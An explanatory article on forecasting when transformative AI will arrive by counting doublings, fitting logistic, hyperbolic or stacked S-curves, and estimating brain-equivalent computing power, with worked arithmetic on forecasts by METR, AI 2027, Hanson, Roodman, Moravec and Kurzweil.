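# Doubling and saturation arguments for when transformative AI will arrive

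## What the arguments claim and what they try to date

Doubling and saturation arguments are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A forecaster picks a quantity with a long record of growth, such as the computing power used to train AI models or the size of the world economy, and reads a date off its curve. Nearly all forecasters who argue this way start from exponential growth, but some expect the curve to carry AI past a decisive level within a few years, while others expect it to flatten first.

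### The pond and the bottle

*The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, retells a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day. Left alone, it would cover its pond in 30 days and choke all other life in the water. The owner decides not to cut it back until it covers half the pond. On what day will that be? The answer is the twenty-ninth day, which leaves one day to save the pond.

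Physicist Albert Bartlett's 1978 article *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* uses bacteria instead of lilies. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00 a.m., the bacteria divide once a minute, and the bottle is full at noon. The bottle is about 3 percent full (1/32) at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. Bartlett asks whether a bacterium would see any problem at 11:55, when 97 percent of the bottle is still empty. He then supposes that the bacteria find three more empty bottles at 11:59. This quadruples their space, but all four bottles are full by 12:02.

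A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so it always takes the same time to double. This doubling time is a day for the lily, a minute for the bacteria, and about ten years for savings at 7 percent interest. A ceiling is a level that the quantity cannot exceed, such as the area of the pond or the volume of the bottle. Saturation is the slowing of growth as a quantity nears its ceiling. (Researchers also call a test saturated once scores on it are too high to tell AI systems apart.) Growth doesn't saturate in either riddle, because the lily and the bacteria keep doubling at the same rate until they fill the pond and the bottle. A threshold is the level at which a forecaster expects the predicted change to happen. In both riddles, the threshold is the same as the ceiling, a full pond or a full bottle.

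### The bottle applied to AI

Stephen Toback's essay *The AI Bottle*, published on a Duke University website in April 2026, applies Bartlett's riddle to AI. Toback says the computing power behind the largest AI models doubles every 3.4 months, and he supposes that AI development is now at "11:55 PM". On that assumption, the world still looks almost empty of superintelligence but is only a few doublings away from "total economic and cognitive displacement". The doubling time is doubtful. Toback credits it to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, but the matching entry in his reference list is a 2018 OpenAI analysis.

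Choosing the clock time is a bigger problem than choosing the doubling time. If it is 11:55, five doublings remain, and at 3.4 months each they take 17 months, which puts noon in September 2027. If it is 11:45, fifteen doublings remain and noon falls in July 2030. If it is 11:30, noon falls in October 2034. The date depends almost entirely on this choice, and Toback offers no reason to prefer 11:55 to the other two. Observers can't infer the time from how full the bottle seems, because nobody has measured how much AI would fill it. Someone hearing the riddle knows the time only because the narrator announced noon in advance. The bacteria don't have that information, and Bartlett himself says that there is "no unique answer" to when an average bacterium would notice.

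Part of Toback's case survives this. He argues against people who infer, from the basic mistakes that AI systems still make, that great changes must be decades away. That inference fails under steady doubling, because the last doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together, so a quantity can look negligible shortly before it is overwhelming. But the present level on its own is poor evidence either way, since a quantity can also look negligible because it is far from any limit.

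### What would count as arrival

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the coming of farming or of industry. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed definition which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

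- It could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

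The rough definition and the detailed one can give different dates. Under the rough one, transformative AI has arrived only if a transition follows, but under the detailed one's item about jobs, it has arrived once the systems are able to do the work, which might be years before employers hand it over. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

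Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition confuse it with the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He adds in a note that an impact of this size need only be more or less locked in by the forecast date, not yet felt, which makes the date even less precise.

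*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions of transformative AI and judges all of them somewhat ambiguous. One that refers to "radical changes" to welfare, wealth or power, for instance, leaves open what would count as radical. This ambiguity affects any forecast that names a year. Even if a curve crosses a threshold on a particular day, the event the threshold represents is not sharply defined, so two forecasters who agree on every number may still disagree about whether it has happened.

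### Four ways of getting a date

Forecasters have drawn dates from growth curves by four kinds of argument, which rest on different premises and can fail separately.

In the simplest argument, a forecaster takes the current level of some quantity, its doubling time, and the level at which AI would become transformative, and calculates how long the remaining doublings will take. The forecast is sound only if growth continues at the same pace, the threshold is in the right place, and crossing it does make AI transformative. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, supplies the best-known data. It measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. In 2025 METR found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it predicted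 that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

Other forecasters expect a slowdown because they believe AI capabilities have a ceiling. They assume they can locate it, either from physical limits or from the shape of the curve so far. To conclude that transformative AI is not near, they must also assume that the ceiling is too low for AI to become transformative. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025 and had slowed since. They think the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, so they do not claim to have refuted METR.

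A third approach uses no AI data and instead counts how many times the world economy doubled in each past era. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides two million years of world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, into three modes of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. World product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, which is eight or nine doublings, and it grew about a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. If the industrial mode ends after a similar number of doublings, the next is due within about a century. This assumes that the eras are real units with datable ends, and that three of them are enough to establish a pattern. Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" it.

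The last kind of argument extrapolates a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This can happen if an economy's growth rate rises with its size, because the doubling time then keeps shrinking. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted such a model to world product since 10,000 BCE and got a median year of 2047. An earlier fit of the same type, to world population, gave 13 November 2026. The premise is that the historical link between size and growth rate still holds, although growth per head in the leading economies has been fairly constant for two centuries. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He suggests the result could mean that output may yet increase enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or that the human system could instead collapse.

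Hanson and Roodman try to date a change in the growth of the whole economy, and they treat AI only as a possible cause. METR's trend, and the S-curve that Ge and colleagues propose instead, concern the ability of AI systems to complete software tasks. If these arguments all pointed to the 2040s, they would corroborate each other less than it might seem, because they would be forecasts of different events.

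### Why the riddles mislead

In the pond riddle, the area under leaves is what the owner measures, what the pond's edge limits, and what kills the fish. In AI, these are different things. Researchers measure training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), test scores or time horizons. The ceilings, if there are any, lie in the supply of data, electricity, chips and money. The outcome is a change in how people work and live. A forecaster therefore has to explain how the measured quantity relates to the ceilings and to the outcome.

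Forecasters have already had difficulty connecting the measured quantity to the outcome. One old forecasting method estimated when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Based on a review of that work, Karnofsky judged in 2016 that they might already have done so, and that this had very limited relevance for forecasting what AI systems could do overall. A forecaster who used that level as the threshold for transformative AI might have counted every doubling correctly and still got the date wrong.

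The unit of measurement can shift as well. A square metre of lily leaf is the same on day 5 as on day 29, but doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete are not equal steps in capability. Counting the doublings treats them as equal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's data.

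Hitting the ceiling is the disaster in the bottle riddle, but in AI it might prevent the transformation. Toback uses the full bottle to stand for total displacement of human work, and he also compares AI models to bacteria running out of nutrients, citing estimates that the stock of high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Yet if developers exhaust their data or electricity before AI can do most human work, and find no substitute, growth slows and the displacement does not come on schedule. Forecasters therefore have to ask whether AI will reach the threshold for transformation or the ceiling on growth first. This question doesn't arise in the riddle, where the two are the same.

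Nobody knows where the ceiling is, but this is a weaker objection to a doubling forecast than it first appears, because each doubling of the ceiling delays the date by only one doubling time. In Bartlett's example, quadrupling the space gives the bacteria two more minutes. The chapter that follows *The Nature of Exponential Growth* in the same book makes this point about farmland. It estimates that at most 3.2 billion hectares are suitable for farming, and warns of a desperate shortage before the year 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person stay as they are. Doubling the land's yield would delay the crisis by only about 30 years. With Toback's doubling time, even a thousandfold error in the ceiling would move the date by ten doublings, or a little under three years.

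However, the reply works only if growth keeps its full pace until it reaches the limit, which seldom happens in practice. The farmland chapter itself predicts that food prices will rise well before the land runs out. Bartlett gave a similar warning about his own calculations of when fossil fuels would run out. He wrote that they "are not predictions of the future", because the extraction of a mineral does not grow exponentially until the last day and then drop to zero. If growth slows early, the date depends on when the slowdown starts, which can't be worked out just from knowing the limit to within a factor of four.

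As the 1972 book points out, anyone who rejects an extrapolated figure is rejecting the assumption that nothing in the system will change, and must specify which factor will change, by how much and when. The same applies to anyone who expects AI progress to flatten. It was as true on day 5 as on day 29 that the lily's exponential growth couldn't last forever, so that fact can't be used to work out how close growth is to its limit.

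## The arithmetic of doubling, limits and dates

A forecaster needs an equation for the curve, and numbers to put into it, to get a date from the fact that growth must stop. Which numbers have to be right depends on the equation. Here, N is the growing quantity, T is its doubling time, H is the threshold and K is the ceiling.

### Waiting for a threshold

A quantity that doubles every T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in a time t. It reaches the threshold when that factor equals H/N, where N is the present level, so

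wait = T × log₂(H/N).

The number of doublings needed to get from one number to a larger one is the base-2 logarithm, log₂, of their ratio. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so log₂(1,000) is just under 10. A quantity that doubles every six months therefore grows a thousandfold in about five years.

Many sources give a growth rate instead of a doubling time. Bartlett calculates the doubling time as T = ln 2 / k, where k is the continuous growth rate, and approximates it as 70 divided by the percentage growth per year. The approximation works for oil consumption growing at 7 percent a year, but it fails at the growth rates common in AI. A quantity that quadruples every year grows by 300 percent a year and doubles every six months, but dividing 70 by 300 gives a doubling time of under three months.

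If the forecaster misjudges the threshold by a factor f, the date moves by log₂(f) doublings, however far away the threshold is, because log₂(fH/N) = log₂(H/N) + log₂(f). For Bartlett's extra bottles, f is 4, so the delay is two doublings. An error of the same factor in the present level moves the date by the same amount. Bartlett found a letter in a Boulder newspaper whose writer made the mistake of seeing no problem with population growth in Boulder Valley because it still had 15 times as much open space as developed land. The whole valley was therefore 16 times the developed part, so development was four doublings from filling it, as the bacteria were at four minutes to noon.

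A similar logarithm appears when growing use runs down a fixed stock, such as an oil field. Bartlett's appendix gives the time to exhaustion as (1/k) × ln(kR/r + 1), where R is the stock, r is this year's use and k is the growth rate of use. A stock that would last 100 years at present rates lasts 30 if use grows at 7 percent a year. A stock four times as large lasts 48 years, which is 18 years longer, or a little less than two doubling times.

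When many doublings remain, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the threshold, because it affects every doubling. If the doubling time is 20 percent longer than the forecaster thinks, the wait is 20 percent longer too. Over ten doublings, that adds the time of two more, the same as setting the threshold four times too low. Over thirty, it adds the time of six more, the same as setting the threshold 64 times too low. When only two doublings seem to remain, an error in the threshold can matter more. A fourfold error either doubles the wait or means that the quantity has already reached the threshold, while a 20 percent error in the doubling time moves the date by less than half a doubling time.

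*Timelines Forecast* (2025) is an appendix to AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. In it, Eli Lifland and a co-author tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out the equations behind their simulation. In its simplest version, AI systems start out able to complete 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and this time horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches a threshold. The two forecasters disagreed about the threshold, which Lifland put at ten years of work and his co-author at six weeks.

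That is an 80-fold disagreement, which comes to 6.3 doublings, or 28 months. The forecasters' range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, affects the date more. The six-week threshold is about ten doublings above 15 minutes of work, so this range puts the date of reaching it anywhere from 25 to 90 months after the start, before the model's other adjustments. titotal also objects that the simulation fixed the starting level at 15 minutes, despite clear error bars in the data. The objection is minor on this curve, as titotal grants, because even a twofold error in the starting level would shift the date by only 4.5 months.

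Some of the error in a doubling time comes from the choice of what to count. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that the number of transistors on leading chips doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Because those chips were also getting bigger, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled more slowly, every 17 months and then every 33. At the later rates, a thousandfold gain takes 21 years in transistors per chip and 27 in transistors per square millimetre.

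Release dates can also distort estimates of doubling time. Suppose a developer finished one system seven months before releasing it and a later system only one month before. If the releases were two years apart, the developer finished the systems 30 months apart, and a doubling time calculated from release dates is a fifth too short. Lifland and his co-author had cited shrinking release delays as a reason to expect faster growth. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make measured growth too fast, so correcting for them lowers the estimate, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

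The length of the record limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a record covers ten doublings, and errors at its two ends add up to one doubling, the doubling time is off by about a tenth. A forecast ten doublings ahead is then off by about one doubling, and a forecast thirty doublings ahead by about three. These estimates assume that growth is exponential and stays so, which measurement cannot guarantee.

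### Growth under a ceiling

The logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve, slows all the way up to its ceiling:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here dN/dt is the speed of growth, r is the percentage growth rate when N is tiny, and the bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. The percentage growth rate is only 5 percent below its initial value when N is at 5 percent of the ceiling, but has fallen by half when N reaches half the ceiling. The absolute amount added each year peaks at this halfway level, which is called the inflection point.

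Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, give the solution, which in terms of r and the date t₀ of the midpoint is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

The ratio of the filled part, N, to the unfilled part, K − N, is easier to work with than this formula. On a logistic curve the ratio grows exponentially for ever, doubling every T = ln 2 / r, which is the doubling time the quantity itself had at the beginning. Marchetti and his co-authors use the ratio to draw S-curves as straight lines. Between 10 and 90 percent of the ceiling, the ratio climbs from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Since log₂(81) is about 6.3, this main part of the rise always takes about 6.3 early doubling times.

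Exponential and logistic growth, both starting at 1 percent of the ceiling with the same early doubling time, compare as follows:

| Early doubling times elapsed | Exponential, % of ceiling | Logistic, % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | past the ceiling | 91 |
| 13.3 | past the ceiling | 99 |

The exponential lily covers the pond after 6.6 doublings, by which time the logistic lily has covered half of it. The logistic lily then needs as long again to reach 99 percent. For the first few doublings, though, the two are hard to tell apart. If the bacteria in Bartlett's bottle grew logistically, the bottle would be 3.0 percent full at 11:55 instead of 3.1 percent, half full at noon, and 97 percent full at 12:05. Someone counting the bacteria at 11:55 could not tell which kind of growth was under way, and a forecaster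 fitting curves to early AI data has the same difficulty.

How much does a ceiling delay the crossing of a threshold below it? Solving the logistic equation for the date at which N reaches H, and subtracting the exponential wait, gives

extra wait = T × log₂((K − N)/(K − H)).

Exponential growth reaches a threshold of 100 times the present level in 6.6 doublings. A ceiling ten times as high as the threshold adds only 0.15 of a doubling time to the wait. A ceiling twice as high as the threshold adds one doubling time, a ceiling 10 percent above it adds 3.4, and a ceiling 1 percent above it adds 6.6, which doubles the wait. If the ceiling is below the threshold, growth never reaches the threshold.

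A forecaster who expects transformative AI soon doesn't need to know the exact ceiling, provided there are good grounds for putting it at several times the threshold. Showing that growth is logistic isn't enough to undermine such a forecast. A critic also has to show that the ceiling is below the threshold or barely above it, which requires knowing where both are. When the two are close, any predicted date is unreliable, because a small change in either can add years to the wait or mean the threshold is never reached.

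These figures assume a logistic curve, on which the slowdown mirrors the take-off. Marchetti and colleagues recommend the logistic because it fits "literally thousands of examples", from the growth of a child's vocabulary to the spread of hybrid corn among Iowa farmers. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve, which biologists have fitted to tumours, grows fastest at about 37 percent of its ceiling. Someone who sees growth peak and assumes a logistic will therefore put the ceiling at twice the present level, when on a Gompertz curve it is 2.7 times that level.

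The modeller also has to choose a baseline, and subtracting it can produce doublings that the original quantity never goes through. Marchetti and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to life expectancy in Norway after subtracting the 45 years that Norwegians could already expect in the mid-nineteenth century. In their fit, the gain above 45 years has a ceiling of 39 years, passes its midpoint in 1930, and takes 113 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling. This implies that the gain at first doubled every 18 years, although life expectancy itself, rising from 45 towards 84, never doubles.

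### Growth that speeds up

Growth like that in Roodman's model, which reaches infinity on a finite date, is hyperbolic. Its simplest equation is

dN/dt = aN^(1+b),

where a and b are positive constants. With b = 0 this would be ordinary exponential growth. With b above zero, the growth rate is aN^b, which rises as N rises, so that every gain speeds up the next one. Dividing both sides by N^(1+b) and integrating gives

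N(t)^(−b) = N(0)^(−b) − abt.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(abN(0)^b). For the left-hand side to be zero, N must be infinite.

The same date comes out of counting doublings. By the last equation, going from N to 2N takes a time of (1 − 2^(−b))/(abN^b). The next doubling starts from 2N, which makes the denominator 2^b times larger, so it takes 2^(−b) times as long. If the next doubling takes T, the one after takes T × 2^(−b), the third T × 2^(−2b), and so on. This is a geometric series, and although it has infinitely many terms its sum is finite:

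T + T × 2^(−b) + T × 2^(−2b) + … = T/(1 − 2^(−b)).

When b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the infinite sequence of doublings takes 2T in total. When each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, 2^(−b) is 0.9, b is about 0.15, and the total is 10T.

Lifland and his co-author gave about 40 percent of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes exactly 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. As titotal observes, this date does not depend on the starting level or on the threshold. Even with a starting time horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the curve predicts a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The formula breaks down after that point, and for 2030 it gives a time horizon of −2542 − 11372i, a complex number.

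A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can still be useful if the forecaster needs only the part before that date. Physicists and economists use plenty of equations that fail somewhere. But thresholds lose most of their influence on the forecast well before the infinite date. On the exponential curve, the six-week and ten-year thresholds are 28 months apart. On the curve with shrinking doubling times, the time horizon passes them about 29 and 37 months after the start, so a forecaster could misjudge the threshold for a "superhuman coder" by a factor of 80 and change the date by less than eight months.

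A Reddit user tested the simulation by changing its starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years under exponential growth. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035, presumably because many runs used the exponential curve. The test is slightly unfair, since someone who believes that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last from 15 minutes onwards needn't believe the same from 15 nanoseconds. But anyone who defends the model this way admits that the date comes from the rate at which doublings shorten, and that this rate was chosen to suit the present.

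The time until the infinite date is the next doubling time divided by the shrink rate. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, a shrink rate of 5 percent gives 90 months, 10 percent gives 45 and 20 percent gives 22.5. The original simulation used 10 percent in every run, which titotal rightly singles out as one of its worst features. Data won't settle the rate quickly. After six doublings, a 10 percent shrink rate has cut the doubling time by 47 percent and a 5 percent rate has cut it by 26 percent. Most growth data are too noisy to distinguish the two, yet they give dates almost four years apart.

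Lifland's updated model of May 2025 put a range on the shrink rate. According to AI 2027, his median for this method moved from 2027 to 2029, and the late end of his 80 percent interval moved from 2039 to 2052. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, credits titotal's criticism with one main correction in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. That correction would have moved the original median about nine months later. The group's successor model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had. The group attributes much of this to lower expectations of how far AI will speed up AI research before coding is fully automated. The arithmetic of accelerating growth would lead one to expect such a large effect from a changed belief about feedback.

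Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes time T, the second T/2, the third T/3, the fourth T/4, and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time, T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), grows without limit, so the curve is finite at every date. A recent fall in doubling times is therefore weak evidence for any particular accelerating curve, because doubling times would also have fallen if growth had moved once to a faster exponential rate and stayed there.

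### S-curves that add up to an exponential

Individual technologies tend to saturate, yet some trends have stayed roughly exponential for decades. The usual explanation is that a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. Burg and Ausubel write the total as a sum of logistic curves,

N(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − tᵢ))),

where each curve i has its own ceiling, early growth rate and midpoint. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, use the same sum, plus a constant starting level, to model the history of AI.

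Such a sum looks exponential only if each curve's ceiling is a fixed multiple of the one before. If a new curve arrives every nine years and each ceiling is ten times the last, the total grows about tenfold every nine years, which means it doubles about every 33 months. If all the ceilings are the same, the total rises by the same amount every nine years, which on average is a straight line.

Burg and Ausubel found almost exactly this in computer chips. They took the densest product of each year from Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel between 1959 and 2013 and identified six waves of growth. In each wave the number of transistors per square millimetre rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely grew for at least three. The waves lasted nine years on average. A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same rate as the exponential they had fitted to the years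 from 1973. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the six waves scored −46 and the best exponential model scored −26, although Burg and Ausubel used the same data to choose the number of waves.

The waves can mislead someone forecasting from inside the trend. A tenfold rise in six years is a doubling every 22 months, so a forecaster who measured only the steep part of a wave would expect a thousandfold gain in 18 years, when the long-run average implies 27. Measuring only the flat part would have led a forecaster to conclude that chips had reached their ceiling, and to be repeatedly wrong before finally being right. *The real cost of sequencing* explains decades of growth in hard drive density in the same way, as overlapping S-curves.

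Gains from different components can multiply instead of adding. If better hardware makes a computer ten times as fast and better software then makes it ten times as fast again, it ends up a hundred times as fast. Growth can then be exponential on average without the steps getting bigger, as long as equal multiplications keep coming at even intervals.

In arguing that AI capabilities may plateau, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with the same early growth rate and evenly spaced midpoints. Well before the first midpoint, every curve grows exponentially, so the product of three curves grows at three times the rate of one. As the curves saturate in turn, the product's growth rate falls to twice a single curve's early rate, then to that rate, then to almost zero. Its doubling time rises from a third of a single curve's early doubling time to half of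 it, then to all of it, and finally becomes infinite. They describe the middle stretch as exponential growth with a shrinking base. It would look exponential only over short periods, because its growth rate keeps falling.

The theorem is correct, but only because it assumes that all the components grow from the outset and that no new one is added, so the growth rate can only fall. The model that Ge and colleagues fit to data is less restrictive. It multiplies a system's basic ability by one plus a term for trained reasoning, which is zero for systems without such training. Growth can therefore speed up again when developers start training systems to reason. A third component could later have the same effect, and no one can rule that out mathematically. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say that whether to expect another breakthrough is a question for experts in the field.

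Marchetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about human populations. A single logistic curve fits animal populations in a fixed habitat, but people keep inventing ways to raise the limit on their numbers. England's population fits two curves, one levelling off at 5 million under medieval technology and another adding up to 48 million after industrialisation. The US population fits four, but other combinations fit equally well, and Marchetti and colleagues concede that "the method does not say what will come next". Forecasters therefore have to assume either that no new curve will follow, if they date a plateau from stacked curves, or that the next one will start on time, if they extend the exponential.

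### Which numbers matter most

| Method | Inputs that move the date most | Inputs that matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth to a threshold | The doubling time; also the threshold, when only a few doublings remain | A distant threshold, or the present level (a tenfold error in either moves the date by 3.3 doublings) |
| Logistic growth to a threshold | Whether the ceiling is above the threshold, and the gap between them if it is small; also the early doubling time | The exact ceiling, once it is about ten times the threshold or more |
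| Hyperbolic growth | The rate at which doublings shorten, and the length of the next doubling | The threshold, once it is many doublings away |
| Stacked S-curves | Whether and when the next curve begins, and how large a gain it brings | The exact shape of curves that have already flattened |

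## Counting hardware doublings to the computing power of a brain

The oldest way to predict when AI will arrive by counting doublings uses the computing power of the human brain as the threshold. If the computing power that $1,000 buys keeps doubling at a known rate, we can estimate how many operations a brain performs per second and calculate the year when $1,000 will buy that much. The prediction also rests on a large assumption, that a machine with as much computing power as a brain will soon be able to do what a brain does.

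### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Moravec, a roboticist, chose the retina because biologists understand its function and programmers had already imitated it. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in an image ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

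The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain's level within a decade. He didn't expect this to produce human-like machines, because nobody would use a $20 million computer to make one artificial person when hiring a real one cost far less. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once 100 million MIPS cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

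That date depends heavily on the doubling time. By Moravec's account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A typical AI program in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of the target. Programs would reach the target in 2015 if capacity doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years.

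Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would mean he and Deep Blue brought equal computing power to the game. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check could have revealed only a very large error.

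### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections instead of scaling up from the eye. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still predicted a $1,000 machine of that power in 2023, also within Moravec's range, because he expected computing power to grow faster.

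Kurzweil had plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time shrank from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001. He explained this by feedback, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and by growing spending on computing. He expected the shrinking of flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His fitted curve was

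log₁₀(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys. On this curve the doubling time is 14 months in 2001 and 11 months in 2023, and it keeps falling, though S never becomes infinite.

In a discussion that *Partisan Review* printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein objected that the brain might be far more complex than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, and a billionfold error by only 26. His own estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives 10^19 calculations a second for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. It gives 10^16 for imitating what each brain region does, and he bases his dates on this lower figure.

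A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so at a two-year doubling time it adds 20 years, not nine. Starting from the value of Kurzweil's curve in 2001, the dates for a $1,000 machine are:

| Doubling time | 10^16 calculations a second | 10^19 calculations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as on Kurzweil's curve | 2023 | 2031 |
| Two years throughout | 2043 | 2063 |

Kurzweil's answer to Rothstein therefore works only if he is right about the pace, and recent hardware has improved more slowly than his curve. John Crox's 2025 *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises an economic model of AI progress, uses data from Epoch AI. In that data, the cost-effectiveness of AI hardware grows 35 to 60 percent a year, doubling every 18 to 28 months. If hardware had improved at that pace since 2001, $1,000 of it in 2023 would have been at least 70 times too slow for Kurzweil's target, and perhaps 3,000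 times.

### Why the genome had an end

Kurzweil's favourite answer to people who doubt such curves is the Human Genome Project, which had a 15-year schedule. He told Fortune that the project was 1 percent complete after seven years, and that critics called it impossible. But something that doubles every year grows from 1 percent to more than 100 percent in seven years, and the project finished slightly early.

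Kurzweil was right to correct the critics, who had treated exponential progress as linear. But he could count the remaining doublings only because the genome has a fixed length, so 1 percent meant 1 percent of a known number of letters. Human intelligence has no known total, so nobody can say what percentage of it a chess program has or how many doublings the program still needs. Forecasters who use the brain's operations per second do have a total to count towards, but only for hardware.

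The doublings gave a date for finishing the genome sequence but not for understanding it, which mattered more to medicine. Kurzweil himself describes the finished sequence as the start of an "even more daunting process" of understanding the genome. Only about 3 percent of the genome codes for proteins, and the proteins interact in ways that the sequence alone does not explain.

### Whether enough hardware is enough

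Moravec had evidence that programs can do more with more computing power. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, with 10 it could follow patches of grey, and with 100 it could follow a road. He attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Computers became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the savings to buy more machines instead of faster ones, so the typical program had about 1 MIPS for three decades. Once the computing power available to AI programs began to double every year, machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

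This is good evidence that too little hardware holds AI back, but much weaker evidence that enough hardware will produce human-level AI, because the methods also changed as computers got faster. Moravec notes that hand-crafted programs did best at 1 MIPS, while programs that learned did better at 100 MIPS. His figure for the brain also assumes very efficient software that imitates groups of a thousand neurons instead of simulating each cell. Programmers had such software for the retina but nothing like it for most of the brain.

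Kurzweil calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His main plan for the software was to scan a brain in fine detail and copy its design, relying on scanners to improve exponentially too. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he grants that the software is the more controversial half of his forecast. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often named 2029 as the year when AI will match people at everything they do. That leaves the software six years to catch up after 2023, when $1,000 was supposed to buy the computing power of a brain, but the hardware trend gives no basis for estimating how long the software will take.

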